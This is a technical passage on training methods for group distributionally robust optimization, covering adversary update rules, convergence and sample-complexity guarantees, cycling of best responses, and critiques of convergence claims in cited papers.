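3. Move the parameters by −η_θ q_g times the gradient of the loss on the same example.

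In practice they use batches of examples and add momentum to the model's step. The adversary adds less than 5% to the running time.

Their guarantee assumes that the loss on every example is non-negative, convex in the parameters and at most B_ℓ, that its gradient has length at most B_∇, and that the parameters stay in a convex set of vectors of length at most B_Θ. For m groups, the expected amount by which the robust loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the optimum is then at most

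2m √(10(B_Θ²B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m)/T).

The proof applies a theorem of Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009) on saddle-point problems with noisy gradients. The factor m comes from sampling one group at a time. Estimating all m losses without bias from a single example requires multiplying the observed loss by m and entering zero for the other groups, which makes the estimates much larger. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with m². With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, the formula requires about 153,000 examples for an error of 0.1 and a hundred times as many for 0.01.

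Sagawa and colleagues present the gradual update as their main improvement on the best-response algorithm of Oren and colleagues. They note that the earlier algorithm had no convergence guarantee and report that they "observed instability in practice under some settings". This is consistent with the trouble Oren and colleagues had at small α, but Sagawa and colleagues mention the instability only in passing, and their experiments do not compare the gradual and best-response adversaries.

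Sagawa and colleagues compared adaptive weights with a fixed alternative that sampled every group equally often, tuning the regularisation and the number of epochs for both methods. Worst-group accuracy was 91.4% with the adversary and 88.0% with equal sampling on the bird photographs, 88.9% and 83.3% on the faces, and 77.7% and 64.8% on the sentence pairs. The sentence pairs give the cleanest comparison, because on the two image datasets the robust method also had a correction for group size that equal sampling lacked. On the sentence pairs, equal sampling did slightly worse in the worst group than ordinary training, which reached 66.4%. Equal sampling seems to have overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others, a mistake that an adversary can correct by shifting weight to the other groups when their losses rise.

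### Why noise favours gradual updates

To choose a best response, the adversary needs accurate loss estimates for every group in every round, which take many examples to compute. A small gradient step needs only estimates that are right on average, because errors in separate rounds tend to cancel before the weights have moved far.

Errors in the estimated group losses do not average out when the adversary takes the maximum. At the saddle point of the two-group example, both losses are 1.5625. If each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.5 with equal probability, the larger estimate is too high in three cases out of four, and its average is 1.8125. This bias is largest where groups tie for the highest loss, and robust training drives the model towards such ties.

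The bias also moves the solution, which is θ = −0.25 without it. Suppose the adversary best-responds to fresh estimates in every round, and the error in the estimated difference between the two losses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At θ = −0.25 the adversary picks each group half the time, but the model stays there only if the weights average (0.375, 0.625). The model's average step is instead zero at about θ = −0.19, where the robust loss is 1.66 rather than 1.56.

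With multiplicative weights, each round changes log(q_1/q_2) by γ times the estimated difference between the losses. If this logarithm stays bounded, its changes must average to zero over a long run. The sampling errors also average to zero, so the true difference, −4θ − 1, must too. The average of θ is therefore −0.25, which is the correct value, although individual values of θ still fluctuate.

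A best-responding adversary can reduce the noise with larger samples or with running averages, though running averages leave it with outdated losses.

*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* raises two further objections to solving the adversary's problem exactly. Early in training, some examples may have a high loss only because the model has not yet learned much about them, but the exact solution weights them as if they were difficult. Later in training, exact weights can make the model overfit to outliers. Small steps help with the first problem because they delay the adversary's response. They protect less against persistent outliers, since a group with mislabelled data keeps a high loss and gains weight in every round.

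### What gradual learning saves in data

In multi-distribution learning, the advantage of small steps can be measured in the number of examples needed. A learner may draw examples from any of n distributions and must find a model whose worst expected loss over them is within ε of the best possible. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) determines how many examples this takes in total by letting both players learn with small steps while treating their needs for data differently.

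One example drawn from the mixture q gives an unbiased estimate of the model's loss under the current weights q. The adversary needs a loss estimate for every distribution, which takes n examples. These examples do not depend on either player's current move, so the adversary can reuse them after the moves change. The algorithm draws one example from each distribution, keeps this set for n rounds, and draws one fresh example for the model in each round, for an average of two examples per round. Reusing the set makes the errors within a block of n rounds dependent, which the proof handles by splitting the rounds into separate sequences.

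For a finite class of H candidate models and a failure probability δ, the total is of order

(log H + n log(n/δ))/ε².

Learning from one distribution already takes about log H/ε² examples, and each further distribution adds to that number instead of multiplying it. Ignoring constants and the factor 1/ε², the total for n = 100, log H = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 is about 10,900, compared with about a million for collecting a full sample from every distribution. Haghtalab and colleagues prove an almost matching lower bound. In the convex setting of group DRO, they report a factor-of-n improvement over the guarantee of Sagawa and colleagues.

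In earlier algorithms for this problem, one player used multiplicative weights and the other gave a full best response, and the best bound on the number of samples grew as 1/ε⁵. Haghtalab and colleagues attribute the extra samples to the best response, which depends on the sample, so each round needs enough data to be accurate by itself. A gradual learner commits to its move before it sees the next sample, so the sampling error is independent of the move and averages out over the rounds.

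They left open whether a similar total holds for an infinite class of models when only its VC dimension d, a standard measure of complexity, is known. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that it does, with a total of order (d + n)/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

These theorems concern the number of examples needed, and they assume convex losses or a learner that can mix models. Haghtalab and colleagues also tested a version for neural networks on the three datasets of Sagawa and colleagues. This version keeps the multiplicative adversary but draws the model's batches in proportion to q instead of weighting the gradients. Worst-group accuracy was higher in seven of eight settings. With standard regularisation on the faces, it rose from 41.7% to 88.9%. The exception was training with early stopping on the sentence pairs, where it fell from 77.7%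 to 43.1%, so the paper's claim that the method works consistently better is too strong.

The experiment also shows that a gradual adversary can work without the weighted gradients that Zhou and colleagues object to, as long as the program can change its sampling often enough.

### Last iterates can circle or move away

The averaging inequality describes θ̄ and q̄, and the final moves can behave quite differently. A game with linear losses shows the problem most clearly. Take two groups with L_1 = 1 − θ and L_2 = 1 + θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and write w = q_1 − q_2. The payoff is 1 − θw, and the saddle point is θ = 0, w = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

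θ ← θ + ηw and w ← w − ηθ.

Squaring and adding gives

(θ + ηw)² + (w − ηθ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + w²).

Every step moves the pair further from the saddle point until one player reaches the limit of its range. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 rounds. Smaller steps slow the growth, but a step size of 1/√t, a common choice in regret theory, does not stop it. With that step size, the squared distance after T rounds is T + 1 times its initial value, provided neither player has reached its limit.

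In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018), Bailey and Piliouras prove the corresponding result for multiplicative weights. They consider games in which each player randomizes over finitely many moves and the equilibrium gives every move positive probability. When both players use multiplicative weights, their strategies move away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary of the simplex, although the averages of those strategies still converge to the equilibrium.

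*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) studies a family of regret-minimising rules, including multiplicative weights, in the limit of infinitely small steps. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability, the players' strategies stay at a constant distance from that equilibrium, in a suitable measure, and repeatedly return arbitrarily close to their starting point. In the linear game, the path is a circle around the saddle point. A step of finite size follows the circle's tangent and lands slightly outside the circle.

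The order of moves also matters. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, the adversary updates first and the model then responds to the new weights. If the players of the linear game take turns in this way with moderate step sizes, the pair stays on a closed curve instead of drifting outwards, but it does not converge to the saddle point.

Curved losses can make the last iterate converge. The quadratic losses of the two-group example pull θ towards the model's best response, which damps the rotation. With η = γ = 0.1, exact losses and alternating moves, the distance from the saddle point shrinks by about 11% per round once the pair is close to it. Small steps therefore do not always cause cycling, and the results of Bailey and Piliouras do not carry over directly to a model with strongly convex losses. The damping is weak in directions where the loss is almost flat, and a large neural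 network may have many of these.

### Optimistic updates

A small change to the gradient step removes the outward drift. Each player replaces its current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, predicting that the gradient will change next by as much as it just did. Popov proposed this in 1980, and such updates are now called optimistic. In the linear game with η = 0.1, simultaneous optimistic steps eventually reduce the squared distance by about 1% per round, while ordinary steps increase it by 1%.

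For the adversary's weights, the optimistic rule is

q_{t+1,i} ∝ q_{t,i} exp(γ(2L_i(θ_t) − L_i(θ_{t−1}))).

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) summarises what is known when both players use this rule in zero-sum games with finitely many moves. The average pair converges at a rate of 1/T, faster than the 1/√T of the ordinary rule. The last iterate also converges, and if the equilibrium is unique, its distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. That factor depends on the game, and Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that no single rate covers all games, since for any number of rounds there is a game in which the last iterate is still far from equilibrium.

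Even small games can be difficult. *Optimism Without Regularization* describes lower bounds that use only two moves per player and apply to a randomly chosen iterate as well as to the last one. The best iterate has a guaranteed convergence rate in games of this size, which is some comfort to practitioners who save many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest validation score.

*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) are about the optimistic rule. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) is about a scheme that combines the two views of the adversary. In this scheme, each player computes an approximate best response to the opponent's current strategy, uses it only as a forecast, and then takes a small multiplicative step against the opponent's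 forecast.

Most of this theory assumes that the players observe exact payoffs. Noise is a bigger problem for optimistic steps than for ordinary ones because the forecast amplifies it. If the errors in g_t and g_{t−1} are independent with variance σ², the error in 2g_t − g_{t−1} has variance 5σ².

### An optimistic optimiser for neural networks

*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* presents ALSO, an optimiser that uses optimistic updates in ordinary training. ALSO subtracts a penalty λKL(q‖p) from the adversary's payoff, where p is a reference weighting, to keep the adversary's weights q from collapsing onto one group.

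The paper first analyses a simpler algorithm with exact gradients, convex losses and penalties of strength τ on both players. It proves that, for a small enough step size γ, the squared distance of the parameters from their solution plus the KL divergence of the weights from their solution shrinks by a factor of 1 − γτ/2 per round, so the last iterate converges for both players. The penalties are essential to this result because the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/τ, but they also shift the saddle point away from that of the original game.

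ALSO uses batches and replaces the model's gradient step with Adam, an adaptive method common in deep learning. Its theorem covers non-convex losses but guarantees only that the parameters become nearly stationary, and it gives no limit for the weights. Reaching a slope of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds with batches of size 1/ε², or 1/ε⁴ examples in total, and the bound can grow as fast as 1/λ⁴ when the penalty is weak.

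In tests on 14 tabular datasets, with a separate weight for every training example, ALSO had the best mean score on 11. It beat the method of Levy and colleagues, which solves the adversary's problem within each batch, on 12 of the 14. Many of the margins were small. On a delivery-time dataset, for example, ALSO's error was 0.5513 and ordinary training's was 0.5519, with standard deviations of about 0.002. The methods also differ in ways other than the adversary's step, so it is unclear from the scores whether changing the weights gradually caused the gains.

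### Prompt-GDRO and the distance from theory to practice

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, published in January 2026, applies an adversary to language models learning to solve mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The method, Prompt-GDRO, regroups problems during training by sorting them into ten bins according to the model's recent success rate on each. A problem changes bins only when its rate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so that chance results do not keep moving it back and forth.

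For each bin b, the adversary keeps a running score and turns it into a weight:

S(b) ← (1 − β)S(b) + β × the mean loss in the bin, and weight(b) = exp(ηS(b)).

The program limits the scores and weights to a fixed range and multiplies each problem's contribution to the gradient by the weight of its bin. Using the mean loss prevents a bin from gaining weight merely because it contains many problems.

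The accompanying theorem comes from substituting the regret bounds for gradient descent and exponentiated gradient into the averaging inequality. It assumes a convex, bounded parameter set, convex losses between 0 and M, and bounded gradients. The paper acknowledges that neural networks violate these conditions and calls the theorem an "idealized online-learning lens". The proof also needs a repair when the losses are sampled, because it bounds the regret against a comparison move fixed in advance, while the best comparison in hindsight depends on the sampling errors. Nemirovski and colleagues handle this dependence, which is one reason their constants are larger.

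A more important difference is the adversary's update rule. In the theorem, the adversary multiplies the old weights by exp(ηL) in every round, so past losses accumulate. The published Prompt-GDRO method exponentiates a running average in which past losses fade, so it is closer to a smoothed best response than to exponentiated gradient. Suppose one of two bins always has a loss 0.5 higher than the other, and η = 1. The accumulating rule eventually gives the worse bin almost all the weight, while the running-average rule settles at weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Its regret then grows by about 0.19 in every round, so the theorem's bound does not apply to it.

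It nevertheless raised the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts from 50.7% to 55.7% on the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% on the 4-billion model, and from 62.0% to 67.6% on the 8-billion model. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to overstate the results of all the methods. In a smaller test on a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with an adversary that used the dataset's own classes, and 39.6% with the running-average adversary. The class-based adversary concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the running-average adversary spread its weight over about 24.

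## What is proved about the model's parameters

Exact iterated best response, in which the model trains to the optimum after each of the adversary's responses, is not guaranteed to converge in general. It can fail to converge even when every group loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Researchers who use iterated best response sometimes write that it converges, but the theorems that could support this claim are about max-oracle descent, in which the model takes only one gradient step after each response.

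### How exact best responses cycle

Both losses in the two-group example, L_1 = (θ − 1)² and L_2 = (θ + 1)² + 1, are strongly convex. Suppose the adversary can choose any weights in the simplex and the model starts at θ = 1. At that point, group 1 has a loss of 0 and group 2 has a loss of 5, so the adversary puts all its weight on group 2. The model then moves to θ = −1, which minimizes L_2, and where group 1 has a loss of 4 and group 2 has a loss of 1. The adversary moves all its weight to group 1, and the model returns to θ = 1.

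The robust loss alternates between 5 and 4 forever, although its minimum is 1.5625. Almost every other starting point leads into the same cycle after one exchange. The only exception is θ = −0.25 when the adversary breaks the tie there with the weights (0.375, 0.625).

Averaging does not fix this. The model's average move is θ = 0, where the robust loss is 2, and the adversary's average weights are (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.375, 0.625).

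The players' regrets explain the failure. A round consists of the model's move followed by the adversary's response. The payoff alternates between 5 and 4, so the model's average loss is 4.5 per round, whereas staying at θ = 0 would have given an average loss of 1.5. Its regret therefore grows by 3 per round. The adversary's average payoff is 1.5 higher than its best fixed weighting would have given, so its regret falls by 1.5 per round. The sum of the two regrets grows by 1.5 per round, but the averaging inequality requires this rate to tend to zero. The model's regret grows because each move is optimal against the previous weights, which the adversary replaces before the round ends.

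A small uncertainty set can stop the cycle. On a chi-square ball around equal proportions, the model's best responses lie between −√ρ and √ρ. If ρ is below 0.0625, group 2 has the higher loss at all of these points, so the adversary's best response stops changing and the model settles at the saddle point θ = −√ρ. For larger ρ, the model alternates between √ρ and −√ρ. With ρ = 0.25, for example, it alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, and the robust loss on the ball alternates between 2.5 and 2. Exact best responses therefore converge in this game only if the adversary is too weak to make the model equalise the two losses.

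### One gradient step per answer

Max-oracle descent avoids the problem because the model moves only a short distance before the adversary responds again. The proof for convex losses is short. Let q_t be the adversary's best response to the current parameters θ_t, and let g_t = Σ q_{t,i} ∇L_i(θ_t) be the gradient the model follows. Then R_q ≤ 0, as for any adversary that best-responds to the current parameters.

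For the model, take any fixed θ in a convex parameter set of diameter D, and let G be an upper bound on the length of the gradients. A gradient step of size η, with a projection back onto the set if necessary, gives

‖θ_{t+1} − θ‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ‖² − 2η g_t·(θ_t − θ) + η²G².

Convexity gives F(θ_t, q_t) − F(θ, q_t) ≤ g_t·(θ_t − θ). When we add up the rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last, so

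R_θ ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The step size η = D/(G√T) makes the right side DG√T. By the averaging inequality, the duality gap of the averaged pair is then at most

DG/√T.

The robust loss of the averaged parameters therefore approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T. This bound lacks the term for the adversary's own regret that appeared in the bound for a multiplicative adversary, so an adversary that knows the exact losses has a better guarantee with best responses than with small steps. If the adversary only comes within ε of its maximum in each round, its regret is at most εT and the gap is at most DG/√T + ε.

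In the two-group example with θ between −1 and 1, D is 2 and G is 4, so the gap is below 0.1 after 6,400 rounds. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning their curvature is at least some μ > 0, step sizes of 1/(μt) keep the model's regret below G²(1 + log T)/(2μ). With μ = 2, reaching a gap of 0.1 then takes about 265 rounds.

This schedule has a simple interpretation in the example. Write w_t = q_{t,1} − q_{t,2} for the model's best response to the latest weights. The gradient step becomes

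θ_{t+1} = θ_t + (w_t − θ_t)/t,

so the model always sits at the average of its best responses so far, which is also its best response to the average of the adversary's weights. Starting from θ = 1, it moves to −1, 0, −0.33, 0 and −0.2, and it then closes in on −0.25. Exact iterated best response differs only in that the model answers the latest weights instead of their average.

### Losses that are not convex

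Neural networks have non-convex losses, and finding the lowest point of φ is then NP-hard in general, as *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* points out. Max-oracle descent still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. A second small game illustrates it. Let θ lie between 0 and 1, and let the group losses be

L_1(θ) = 2θ − θ² and L_2(θ) = 1 − θ².

The losses cross at θ = 0.5, where φ has its minimum of 0.75. For any fixed weights the weighted loss curves downward, so the model's best response is at 0 or 1, where φ is 1. Exact best responses alternate between these endpoints. (Their mean is the optimum, but only because the game is symmetric.)

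Max-oracle descent does better: with small steps, θ gets close to 0.5 from any start strictly between 0 and 1. Below 0.5, group 2 has the higher loss and a gradient step on its loss increases θ, while above 0.5, group 1 has the higher loss and the step decreases θ.

The theory covers such cases through weak convexity. A function φ is ℓ-weakly convex if φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is convex. In the example ℓ is 2, and adding θ² turns φ into max(2θ, 1), which is convex. The robust loss has this property whenever every group loss is ℓ-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the change in θ. Adding (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² then makes each group loss convex, so every weighted loss becomes convex, and so does their maximum, the robust loss. A weakly convex function can have kinks, but only downward-pointing ones, like the bottom of a V.

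Because the slope of φ jumps at a kink, the theorems bound the slope of the Moreau envelope φ_λ instead. If λ is below 1/ℓ, the function φ(w) + ‖w − θ‖²/(2λ), whose minimum over w defines the envelope, is strongly convex and has a single minimiser ŵ. The envelope then has the gradient

∇φ_λ(θ) = (θ − ŵ)/λ.

Because ŵ is a minimiser, the envelope's gradient at θ is also a subgradient of φ at ŵ. So if that gradient has length at most δ, θ lies within λδ of a point where φ has a subgradient of length at most δ.

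### The theorem for max-oracle descent

Jin and colleagues prove a bound on this slope with λ = 1/(2ℓ). They assume that F is ℓ-smooth and L-Lipschitz, so that its value changes by at most L times the change in its arguments, and that the adversary always comes within ε of its maximum. The model takes steps of size γ/√(T + 1), and the algorithm returns one of its iterates, θ̂, at random. Then

E‖∇φ_λ(θ̂)‖² ≤ 2(Δ + ℓL²γ²)/(γ√(T + 1)) + 4ℓε,

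where Δ is the difference between φ_λ at the starting point and the minimum of φ.

The first term shrinks as 1/√T. The bound is on the square of the slope, so reaching a slope of δ takes on the order of 1/δ⁴ steps. If ℓ, L, Δ and γ are all 1 and the adversary is exact, the bound guarantees a root-mean-square slope of at most 0.1 after about 160,000 steps. The second term does not shrink with more training. If the adversary misses its maximum by 0.01 each time and ℓ = 1, the bound allows a slope of 0.2 however long the model trains.

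A short argument gives the same constants. Let ŵ_t be the minimiser that belongs to θ_t. The envelope at θ_{t+1} is a minimum over w, so inserting ŵ_t gives an upper bound on it:

φ_λ(θ_{t+1}) ≤ φ_λ(θ_t) + 2ηℓ g_t·(ŵ_t − θ_t) + η²ℓL².

The weighted loss F(·, q_t) never exceeds φ, and at θ_t it is at most ε below φ. Together with smoothness this yields

g_t·(ŵ_t − θ_t) ≤ φ(ŵ_t) − φ(θ_t) + ε + (ℓ/2)‖ŵ_t − θ_t‖² ≤ ε − ℓ‖ŵ_t − θ_t‖².

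The last inequality holds because ŵ_t minimises a strongly convex function, so φ(θ_t) exceeds φ(ŵ_t) by at least (3ℓ/2)‖ŵ_t − θ_t‖². The distance from θ_t to ŵ_t is the envelope's slope divided by 2ℓ. Each step therefore lowers the envelope by η/2 times the squared slope, apart from errors of at most 2ηℓε + η²ℓL². The envelope can fall by no more than Δ in total, which limits the average squared slope.

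The argument assumes only that the adversary's payoff is within ε of the maximum. The bound therefore holds whichever best response the adversary picks at a tie, and even if its weights jump from one round to the next.

### What a near-stationary point offers

Suppose the envelope's slope at θ is δ. Every subgradient of φ at the nearby point ŵ is a weighted sum Σ q_i ∇L_i(ŵ), with weights that are a best response at ŵ. The guarantee therefore amounts to the existence of a best response q̂ at ŵ for which

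‖Σ q̂_i ∇L_i(ŵ)‖ ≤ δ.

When the group weights range over the simplex, q̂ puts weight only on groups that tie for the highest loss at ŵ. Since ŵ is within δ/(2ℓ) of θ, the losses of these groups at θ are within Lδ/ℓ of the highest loss there. The q̂-weighted sum of their gradients at θ has norm at most 1.5δ.

Lowering the losses of the worst groups requires conflicting changes to the parameters, so no small change from ŵ lowers all of these losses at a rate faster than δ. This result is useful because it rules out an easy improvement to the trained model for every badly served group at once.

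The balancing weights may differ from the weights the adversary is playing. In the first two-group example at θ = −0.24, the weights (0.375, 0.625) almost balance the gradients, but the adversary puts all its weight on group 2, so the training gradient is 1.52. Someone monitoring the size of that gradient would conclude that the model is far from done.

Near-stationarity also does not imply a low robust loss. In the non-convex example, θ = 0 is exactly stationary because the worst group there, group 2, has zero gradient. A model that starts at θ = 0 stays there with a robust loss of 1, the highest value in the range. The theorem's guarantee holds at this point as well as at the optimum, θ = 0.5.

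### Small steps on two time scales

*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* proves a similar guarantee when both players take gradient steps and the adversary's steps are much larger than the model's. When the adversary's payoff is linear, the proof uses step sizes of order 1/ℓ for the adversary and δ⁴/(ℓ³L²D²) for the model, where D is now the diameter of the uncertainty set. Ignoring the constants, a target slope of δ = 0.1 requires the adversary's steps to be 10,000 times as large as the model's.

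At a tie, a tiny change in the parameters can change the best weights completely. The proof therefore tracks the adversary's shortfall in payoff, φ(θ_t) − F(θ_t, q_t), instead of the distance from q_t to the best response. The robust loss changes by at most L² times the model's step size per round, so the adversary faces almost the same problem throughout a block of rounds, and ordinary gradient ascent makes its average shortfall small. This average plays the role of the oracle error ε in the theorem of Jin and colleagues.

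The table compares the guarantees. In it, δ is the excess robust loss for convex losses and the slope of the envelope for non-convex losses.

| Procedure | Group losses | Guarantee for θ | Order of model steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact iterated best response | Strongly convex | None in general | None |
| Max-oracle descent, exact adversary | Convex | Average iterate is near the minimum of φ | 1/δ² |
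| Max-oracle descent, exact adversary | Smooth, non-convex | Random iterate is near-stationary | 1/δ⁴ |
| Two-time-scale gradient steps, exact gradients | Smooth, non-convex | Random iterate is near-stationary | 1/δ⁶ |
| Two-time-scale gradient steps, sampled gradients | Smooth, non-convex | Random iterate is near-stationary | 1/δ⁸ |

*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* lists 1/δ⁶ for max-oracle descent as well, because it counts the gradient steps an adversary needs to find its maximum. An adversary that sets group weights can compute the maximum directly from the group losses, without these steps. With exact losses, best responses therefore have the better bound in the non-convex case too.

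This advantage disappears when the group losses are estimated from samples. Keeping the oracle error near δ² requires estimating each group loss to about that accuracy, which takes on the order of 1/δ⁴ examples per step. Over 1/δ⁴ steps, the total is on the order of 1/δ⁸ examples, the same as for two-time-scale steps.

The paper's experiments support small steps, but only for an adversary that alters images. On three image datasets, classifiers trained with one adversary step per model step reached higher accuracy in the same time than classifiers trained with 20. Much of that advantage could come from the time the 20 steps take, and the model's learning rate was also 20 times smaller in the one-step runs. The result therefore has little bearing on group weights.

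More complicated algorithms already had better rates when the paper appeared. It cites two methods with three nested loops that need on the order of 1/δ³ gradients, ignoring logarithmic factors. Some later work has tried to make the two time scales easier to use, including TiAda, a method cited by Lin and colleagues that adapts the time scales during training.

In convex games, two-time-scale steps can also find an approximate saddle point without averaging. The paper proposes running the algorithm twice, once with a slow model and once with a slow adversary, then pairing the model from the first run with the adversary from the second. It uses two runs because a single run gives no guarantee for the fast player's final move.

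### Where the convergence claim comes from

*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) trains classifiers to be equally accurate for different groups of people, such as men and women. Its method, FairDRO, has a separate adversary for each class the model predicts. The main text cites Zhou and colleagues for the claim that standard iterated best response has a convergence guarantee for θ under some regularity assumptions.

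Zhou and colleagues prove no such guarantee. They cite a textbook, Tim Roughgarden's *Twenty Lectures on Algorithmic Game Theory* (2016), for convergence to the equilibrium, and do not name the "mild assumptions" they rely on. The only convergence result they describe in any detail is about the averaged pair in primal-dual methods, the alternative they argue against.

Best responses converge in finite potential games, where a single function falls whenever any player improves its own position. Traffic games in which drivers choose routes are a standard example. The two-group game is not a potential game. In one cycle, the adversary gains 5, the model cuts its loss by 4, the adversary gains 3, and the model cuts its loss by 4 again. Both players are then back where they started, so a function that fell at every move would have to be lower than its own value at the same point, which is impossible.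 Strong convexity of the losses does not prevent this cycle.

In an appendix, Jung and colleagues instead cite Jin and colleagues for the claim that standard iterated best response converges to an approximately stationary point. This citation does lead to a theorem, but the theorem is about max-oracle descent. It suits FairDRO better because FairDRO's model takes gradient steps and never trains to the optimum for fixed weights. The match is still inexact, because FairDRO's adversary does not respond after every step.

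### Training outside the assumptions

Suppose the adversary responds to losses that are k steps old. Each model step changes a group loss by at most ηL², so the old losses are wrong by at most kηL², and the adversary falls at most 2kηL² short of its maximum. With this shortfall as the oracle error and the best step size, reaching a given slope takes 1 + 4k times as many steps as it would without delay. The bound for convex losses grows by the same factor.

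Zhou and colleagues change the weights once per epoch, which is a little over 2,000 steps on their largest dataset. Even if they computed exact losses at the end of each epoch, the weights would be about 1,000 steps old on average and the factor would be about 4,000, so a run of 300,000 steps would have the same guarantee as about 75 steps of max-oracle descent. Jung and colleagues also update once per epoch, except when they fine-tune a language model, where they update every 100 steps and the factor is about 200. These figures are for the worst case, in which every step moves the losses in the same direction.

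The two-group example shows the effect of delay without such a pessimistic assumption. Suppose an epoch moves the model a fraction s of the way to its best response. Once θ has crossed the tie at −0.25, it stays between

−0.25 − 0.75s and −0.25 + 1.25s.

With full best responses (s = 1), the model's parameter ranges from −1 to 1. With s = 0.1, it ranges from −0.325 to −0.125, and the robust loss stays below 1.77. With s = 0.5, the parameter can settle into a cycle between −1/3 and 1/3, where the robust loss alternates between 1.78 and 2.78. The length of an epoch therefore matters less than how far the model moves during the epoch, which also depends on the learning rate.

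Noisy readings and the outdated losses of rarely sampled groups also add to ε. A smaller step size reduces the error from outdated losses but not the noise.

FairDRO also departs from the theorem in that its players use different losses. The model lowers the cross-entropy, a smooth loss that depends on how confident its predictions are, while the adversary responds to the 0–1 loss, the fraction of wrong predictions. Jung and colleagues need the 0–1 loss to link the objective to gaps in accuracy, but it gives the model no useful gradient.

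Error rate and cross-entropy can rank groups differently. Suppose the model makes few but very confident mistakes on group A, where its error rate is 10% and its cross-entropy is 0.7. On group B it makes more mistakes with less confidence, so its error rate is 20% and its cross-entropy is 0.4. An adversary on the simplex that maximizes error rate would choose group B, although group A has the higher cross-entropy. This choice falls 0.3 short of the maximum of the model's objective, and with ℓ = 1 the theorem's bound on the slope is about 1.1.

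Jung and colleagues argue that the weighted cross-entropy is an upper bound on the weighted 0–1 loss if all the weights are positive. But their uncertainty set also contains negative weights. With two groups, the adversary's best response gives the groups weights of (1 + √ρ)/2 and (1 − √ρ)/2, so one weight is negative whenever ρ exceeds 1. When tuning ρ, they tried values up to 100, where the weights are 5.5 and −4.5.

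A negative weight turns a convex loss into a concave one. The guarantee for convex losses therefore fails even for logistic regression, which Jung and colleagues use on their tabular data. An exact best response by the model may not exist, because the model could lower the weighted loss without limit by making its predictions for the negatively weighted group ever worse. The non-convex theorem still holds with negative weights if the group losses are smooth, but with larger constants.

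Smoothness is doubtful for many neural networks. ResNet18, which Jung and colleagues train on images, uses rectified linear units, which output the larger of their input and zero. These units can give the loss kinks that point upward or downward, and an upward kink violates weak convexity for every ℓ. Even in networks without kinks, the gradients can change ever faster as the parameters grow, so a single ℓ may not exist unless the parameters stay in a bounded region.

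The experiments also differ from the theorem in their optimiser and choice of final model. Zhou and colleagues train with Adam and Jung and colleagues with a variant of it, whereas the theorem assumes plain gradient steps of constant size. Jung and colleagues report the model from the last epoch, while the theorem covers one picked at random from the whole run. A random pick would often be a poorly trained early model, so few practitioners would want to use it.

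## Why the adversary's weights oscillate

The theorems for max-oracle descent cover only the model's parameters, θ. The adversary's weights can keep jumping long after θ has nearly stopped moving, because near a tie, a tiny change in the group losses can cause a large change in the best-response weights. Jung and colleagues saw this jumping in their experiments and adopted a gentler update because of it.

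### When the weights settle with the parameters

Suppose that θ_t converges to θ* and that q_t is a best response to θ_t in every round. The uncertainty set U is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of the weights approaches a limit q′. In every round, and for every q in U,

F(θ_t, q_t) ≥ F(θ_t, q).

Taking the limit along the subsequence gives F(θ*, q′) ≥ F(θ*, q), so q′ is a best response to θ*. If θ* has only one best response, every such limit equals it, and the weights converge. This is a special case of the maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959. The argument also works if the adversary misses its maximum by an amount that shrinks to zero.

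On the simplex, the weights q eventually stop changing. For example, if the worst group's loss at θ* is 0.1 above all the others, that group stays the worst once every loss is within 0.04 of its limit, so q is constant from then on.

At a tie, the argument shows only that the weights approach the set of best responses. In the two-group example at θ = −0.25, that set is the whole simplex, and the weights can move around in it forever without lowering the adversary's objective. The robust loss φ still converges because it is continuous, so someone who monitors only φ would not notice the weights jumping.

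### Why robust training leads to ties

Suppose that a single group has the highest loss at the minimum of φ on the simplex. That group still has the highest loss after any small change in the parameters, so φ equals its loss nearby, and its loss must also have a local minimum at that point. At a robust solution, therefore, either two or more groups tie for the highest loss or no small change in the parameters can lower the worst group's loss.

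*Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a stronger result for models trained on several competing losses. Informally, the model with the lowest maximum loss makes all the losses equal, provided that some parameter value equalises them and the minimiser is unique. These two conditions are not quite enough. For example, if the constant in L_2 is 10 instead of 1, the two losses are equal at θ = −2.5, where both are 12.25, but the unique minimum of φ is at θ = −1, where the losses are 4 and 10. The result holds if it is also true that no other parameter value lowers all the losses below their common value at the equalising point, because that point then minimises the maximum and, by uniqueness, is the only one that does.

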